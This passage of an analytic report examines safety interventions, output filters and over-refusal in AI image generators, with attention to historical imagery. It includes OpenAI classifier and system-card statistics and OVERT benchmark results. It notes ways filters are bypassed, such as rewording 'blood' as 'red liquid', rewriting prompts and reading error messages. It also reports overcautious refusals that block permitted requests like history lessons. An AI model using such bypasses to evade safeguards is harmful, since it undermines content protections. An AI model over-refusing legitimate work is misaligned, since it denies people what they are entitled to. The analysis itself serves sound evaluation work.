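The value of preference tuning would depend on the judges. People without specialist training may prefer a Viking in a horned helmet or an ornate Doric capital because it looks familiar, and tuning would then reinforce the error. Historians could provide better comparisons, but only for a small part of the past. *DiverseGRPO* found that such tuning reduced variety, which would also be a problem in images of a Roman crowd.

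Further training can also undo earlier safety work. Friedrich and colleagues took the generator that had seen no unsafe images and trained it further on a small set of safe photographs. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 percentage points. A developer who tunes a filtered model on harmless museum photographs therefore has reason to repeat the safety tests.

### Choosing between the three interventions

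The entries on historical damage in this table are partly inference, because the experiments mostly measured everyday objects, artists' styles and unsafe content.

| | Filtering training data | Steering during generation | Erasing from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need a named target? | It needs a category and a classifier that recognises it | Yes, as a description or a classifier | Yes, usually a word or phrase |
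| Does it survive release of the weights? | Yes, although later training can weaken it | No, because users can delete the code | Largely |
| How could it damage legitimate historical pictures? | It can remove war photographs and nudes from what the model learns | It can remove weapons, wounds or nudity from a scene that needs them | It can distort related objects and styles, often from the same period |
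| Can a developer reverse the damage? | Only with further training on the missing images | Yes, for each request | By returning to the original weights |

Filtering and erasure are the only lasting options for a company that releases its weights. A company that runs the generator on its own servers can steer it instead, with different settings for a history publisher and a children's app.

Steering also suits anachronisms better than erasure does, because whether an object is wrong depends on the date. Erasing smartphones would keep them out of images of the 1950s, but also out of images of 2026. A system could instead steer away from smartphones just for prompts that name an earlier period, if it knew when smartphones appeared. It would still need a source for what a person in the 1950s should be holding.

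## Blocking outputs with filters, and refusing too much

Filters block a user's request or withhold the finished image. They don't require retraining the generator, and they can stop content that nobody managed to remove from it. But filters can also block legitimate uses by mistake, leaving a history teacher, for example, without a picture.

### Checks on the prompt, the upload and the finished picture

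In 2023, OpenAI checked DALL-E 3's prompts in several ways. ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt, a classifier screened the conversation, and blocklists caught particular terms. Users can often avoid these checks by changing the wording, such as by writing "red liquid" instead of "blood". OpenAI concluded that checking text was not enough.

Checks on uploaded pictures became more important with GPT-4o, which can alter images that users supply. OpenAI (2025) lists this image-to-image generation among the capabilities that brought new risks. The prompt "put this man in the front row" breaks no rule, but the result might if the user has uploaded one photograph of a living politician and another of a Nazi rally. For Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses prompts and uploads together to catch malicious edits. OpenAI was stricter when it first released its video generator Sora 2, restricting uploads of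 any image featuring a photorealistic person. Such a rule makes it harder to fake videos of living people, but it could also stop a museum from animating its own portrait photographs.

Only a check on the finished picture can catch a fault the user did not request, such as a short, tight costume on a nurse in 1916. However, this check runs after the company has paid to generate the picture and the user has waited for it.

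### How OpenAI built DALL-E 3's filter

OpenAI published a detailed account of one output filter, DALL-E 3's 2023 classifier for "racy" pictures (those with nudity or sexual content). OpenAI's current filters use a reasoning model instead, but anyone building a filter for historical errors would face the same two problems as the 2023 classifier: unreliable labels and faults that occupy only a small part of the picture.

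The classifier has two parts. CLIP, the model that Offert studied, converts the picture into numbers that describe its content. A small second model turns those numbers into a safety score, and the system can block a picture whose score crosses a threshold. To build the classifier, OpenAI trained only the second model and kept CLIP frozen.

To train the small model, OpenAI needed many pictures labelled as racy or not. It first labelled a picture unsafe if a text classifier had flagged its prompt. Some of these labels were wrong, because an unsafe prompt can still produce a harmless picture. To correct them, OpenAI used a Microsoft service that scores how likely an image is to be racy. The service's yes-or-no classifications were unreliable, so OpenAI ranked pictures by score, checked an evenly spaced sample of 1,024 by hand, and used the results to choose a better cut-off.

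The classifier also missed pictures that were offensive only in a small area. OpenAI made training examples of these by replacing a fifth of a harmless picture with part of a racy one. With only these examples, the classifier could have learned to flag any picture with a pasted patch, so OpenAI made a matching set with harmless patches in the same places. OpenAI also had the classifier score three sections of each finished picture, instead of only the centre, and used the highest score.

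The table shows how many of 64 difficult racy images each version caught, and how often it flagged harmless pictures in a separate test. Each row adds a change to the version above it.

| Version of the classifier | Caught, of 64 | Detection rate | False alarms in the separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken mostly from prompts | 1 | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 | 10.9% | 16.9% |
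| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's scores | 24 | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 31 | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste images | 41 | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| Three sections examined | 50 | 78.1% | 10.4% |

The first round of label cleaning helped most, raising the number caught from 7 to 24. All 64 images were racy, so a filter that flagged everything would have caught them all. But false alarms also fell, so the classifier did not improve merely by flagging more pictures.

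The last change left the false alarm rate at exactly 10.4%, although using the highest of three scores can only make a filter stricter. The harmless pictures in that test may have been square, which would make the three sections identical. It is therefore unclear how much this change would raise false alarms for wide or tall pictures.

### What the 2026 filters catch

In April 2026, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with 3,112 hostile prompts written to produce images that break its content policy. An automatic grader judged each image ten times and used the consensus as its verdict on whether the image broke the policy. OpenAI then measured the filters' recall, the share of violating images that they caught. It ran the same prompts several times in thinking mode because the first run produced too few violating images to measure recall well.

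| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 | 406 |
| Recall of the two checks together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

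In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violating images, and the prompt check caught 60 of them. The other 27, or 0.9% of all 3,112 attempts, passed both checks. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, about 20 images would have passed both, so the checks share some weaknesses but mostly make up for each other's misses.

The filters have lower recall in thinking mode, but about the same share of violating images gets through because the model produces far fewer before filtering. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a hostile request into a safe one and respond to the safe version. This probably removes the most obvious violations and leaves the filters with harder cases, which would explain the lower recall. The difference between 0.9% and 0.8% is too small to show that either mode is safer.

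These results do not measure how many harmless pictures the filters blocked. The card counts an output as safe if it broke no rule or a filter blocked it, so a system that blocked every picture would score 100%.

OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. Violating images got through on 1.09% of hostile prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 1.64% differs from the 0.9% in the earlier card, so figures from different cards are not comparable.

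The filters' share of the work varies greatly by subject. The table gives Sunburst's results for four categories.

| Category of hostile prompt | Generator made a safe picture | Filters blocked the result | Violating picture got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |

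Nearly all the protection against sexual content came from the filters. In the other three categories, the generator usually produced a picture that broke no rule. The extremism category had no failures, but its percentages are consistent with as few as 39 prompts. With 39 prompts, a true failure rate of 7% could still produce no failures by chance.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for Images 2.6, the version released in November 2026, with its own safety evaluations.

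An outside audit of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows what can happen when filters are weak. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 Grok-generated images. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people whom Google's Gemini judged to look 18 or younger. The audit also found illegal Nazi and Islamic State material. These percentages come from a live service, so they do not show how Grok would perform on OpenAI's hostile prompts.

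### What a filter for historical error would need

OpenAI's checks let through historical errors that break no content rule, as with the 1850 doctor's coat, and its tests can even count an image with such an error as a success. Suppose a hostile prompt asks for mutilated British soldiers on the Somme in 1916. If the generator produces healthy soldiers in late-1930s battledress, the test counts the image as safe, although the uniform is wrong and the battle looks bloodless.

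A filter for historical error would have to check the original prompt as well as the picture, because the user may have asked for the anachronism. It would also need facts about the period, like the notes that helped GPT-4o in Park and colleagues' experiment. For a picture of the Somme, the system could look up British uniforms of 1916 and then check whether any soldier is wearing battledress.

OpenAI's cut-and-paste method could help to train such a filter, because a misplaced wristwatch, like a small offensive area, may take up very little of a picture. Developers could insert objects into old photographs, as Park and colleagues did for AnachroBench, using some objects from the wrong period and some from the right one.

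Even an imperfect filter could be useful, because historical errors are common. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 generated historical pictures contain an anachronism, close to the rate HistVis found for Stable Diffusion 3, and that a filter catches 75% of these but mistakenly flags 10% of the other 800. It flags 230 pictures, of which 150 are wrong, and lets 770 through, of which 50 are wrong. The share of pictures reaching users that are wrong falls from 20% to 6.5%.

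The 80 accurate pictures that the filter flags would probably include many unusual ones. It might flag a picture of James McCune Smith, the Black physician who practised in New York in 1850, if its model was trained mostly on pictures of white doctors from that period. Replacing every picture that looked unlikely would strengthen the generator's narrow defaults. The filter therefore needs a third possible answer for cases where the evidence is inconclusive. When the filter can establish an error, generating a corrected picture would usually serve the user better than showing nothing.

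### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Over-refusal means blocking or declining a request that breaks no rule. Google admitted in 2024 that Gemini had become too cautious in this way. Even an accurate filter can produce many such refusals if violating requests are rare.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 breaks the rules, and that a filter catches 96% of violating requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, although the 96% is close to the recall of Images 2.0 in standard mode. Out of a million requests:

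- 1,000 break the rules, and the filter blocks 960 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and the filter blocks 9,990 of them.

The filter blocks 10,950 requests in total, and 91% of them are harmless. In general, if $p$ is the share of requests that break the rules, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{harmless share of blocked requests} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + rp}$$

Raising recall to 100% would hardly change the result, since 9,990 of the 10,990 blocked requests would still be harmless. To reduce the share of blocked requests that are harmless to half, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

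Adding checks can make over-refusal worse. If three checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block about 3%. In the Images 2.0 test, adding the prompt check to the image check raised recall from 87.3% to 96.1%, but the card does not report how many harmless requests the extra check blocked.

Small error rates also affect many people at the scale of current products. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 40 million wrongly blocked requests a week.

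Better classifiers can reduce false alarms without catching fewer violations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a new OpenAI classifier for child sexual abuse material. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse.

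### Measured over-refusal in image generators

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of over-refusal in image generators. They collected 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, such as one for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. They adapted most of them from an existing set of harmless requests to chatbots. The requests about violence and discrimination in that set were too mild, so they had a language model write new prompts for those topics.

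The same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, removed prompts that seemed harmful. People who checked samples of the remaining prompts agreed that over 92% in each category were harmless. Cheng and colleagues then ran each prompt eight times through another model, Chameleon, and kept those it often refused. The refusal rates in OVERT are therefore much higher than ordinary users would see.

They tested five systems on a smaller set of 1,800 harmless prompts and on 1,785 harmful ones. In the last column, a harmful prompt counts as handled safely if the system refused it or produced a picture that a panel of vision-language models judged harmless.

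| System | Harmless prompts about violence refused | All harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.5% | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer service | 15.0% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 32.5% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 86.5% | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 34.0% | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.898) between safety and over-refusal, which they describe as a fundamental trade-off. But the table also shows that a better filter can increase safety and reduce over-refusal. DALL-E 3's developer service refused fewer harmless prompts and handled more harmful ones safely than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its text filter, which uses a language model to judge the request.

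The two versions of DALL-E 3 differed widely in how often they refused, although both used the same generator. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter rules in ChatGPT because it serves a broader public. If so, most of the extra refusals came from a policy decision rather than a technical limit.

FLUX1.1 Pro did worst on violence. It refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts and 97.0% of the harmful ones, so its filter barely distinguished between them. This was partly because Cheng and colleagues set its tolerance for risky content to the lowest level. The filter also checks only the finished image, and a harmless battle scene can look much like a harmful one.

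Some of these refusals may have been justified. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused almost nothing, and the panel judged 6% of the pictures it made from the harmless prompts about violence to be harmful. That share is still far below FLUX1.1 Pro's refusal rate.

Other refusals suggest that filters respond to the wording of a prompt more than to its meaning. One system refused a harmless prompt for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but accepted the harmful version, which described people in a dim warehouse marking the routes on a map. Across all the prompts about illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts than the harmful ones.

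OVERT has no category for war, slavery or genocide, and it covers religion only as one ground for discrimination. Its violence category is the closest to war, but the prompts there use deliberately exaggerated language, so a plain request for a battlefield might be refused less often. The direct evidence on historical subjects consists of individual cases, such as Gemini's refusal to show Tiananmen Square and Meta's refusal of the prompt "pope". Richardson-Walden's remarks on blocked words suggest a wider problem but do not measure it.

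OVERT's method could supply the missing figures. Cheng and colleagues generated test prompts for a different policy by changing the instructions to the language model. In one example, they allowed copyrighted works only if the author had died, and the new prompts mentioned *Hamlet* and Van Gogh's paintings. A developer could generate harmless prompts about slave markets, trench warfare and religious persecution in the same way, though historians would need to check them. New tests would also have to cover newer systems, because OpenAI and Google have since retired DALL-E 3 and Imagen.

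### Rewriting, adjustable thresholds, explanations and appeals

One remedy is to rewrite a harmless prompt so that the filter accepts it. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash do this for two categories, then checked by hand whether each new prompt kept the original meaning. The table gives refusal rates before and after rewriting.

| Category | Meaning kept | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro |
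|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Rewriting prompts nearly eliminated DALL-E 3's refusals but often changed what the user had requested. It helped less with FLUX1.1 Pro, probably because its filter checks the image rather than the prompt.

The rewriter either added a safe context, such as education, or replaced the sensitive words. Adding context generally kept the meaning, while replacing words often distorted it. This difference could be serious for historical prompts. If a teacher asks for captives chained below deck on a slave ship, changing the prompt to "a crowded sailing ship" would probably get it past every filter but would leave out slavery. Adding "for a school lesson on the Atlantic slave trade" would keep the subject.

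Images 2.0's thinking mode carries a similar risk, since it also turns prohibited requests into safe ones. A user who asks for a massacre and receives a peaceful village may not realise that the system has changed the request. A visible note about the change would prevent this.

Developers can also adjust how strict some filters are. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) presents an image filter built on Google's small open model Gemma 3. Some earlier filters only labeled images safe or unsafe, whereas this one gives each image a score and lets developers set the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms. No threshold can separate two images with the same score, such as a Nazi poster intended for a lesson and the same poster intended for a rally.

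An explanation can help the user to correct a blocked request. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that GPT-Image-2 blocked a picture of two women in goth make-up leading an aerobics class, even with moderation set to low. The error message gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the user could tell that the prompt had passed but the finished picture had not. Describing the costumes differently might therefore help. A teacher who asked for a battle scene and saw "output" and "violence" would similarly learn that the battle was allowed but the wounds in the picture were not. Such details can also help people evade the filter.

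According to the same user, ChatGPT always produced the picture. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse for DALL-E 3, with ChatGPT refusing more often than the developer service. ChatGPT may have rewritten the user's prompt so that the clothing was more modest, but one user's report is not enough to establish a general pattern.

OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not describe a way to appeal a blocked picture. Appeals could correct mistakes that rewriting the prompt cannot fix, such as a filter that rejects every accurate picture of a concentration camp. But if OpenAI wrongly blocked 40 million requests a week and one user in 1,000 appealed, reviewers would receive 40,000 cases a week. Human review might also take too long for a teacher who needs the picture by the next morning. A slower, more thorough model could handle most appeals, much as OpenAI's grader judges each test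 picture ten times. Successful appeals would also give developers real examples of harmless requests that their filters had blocked.
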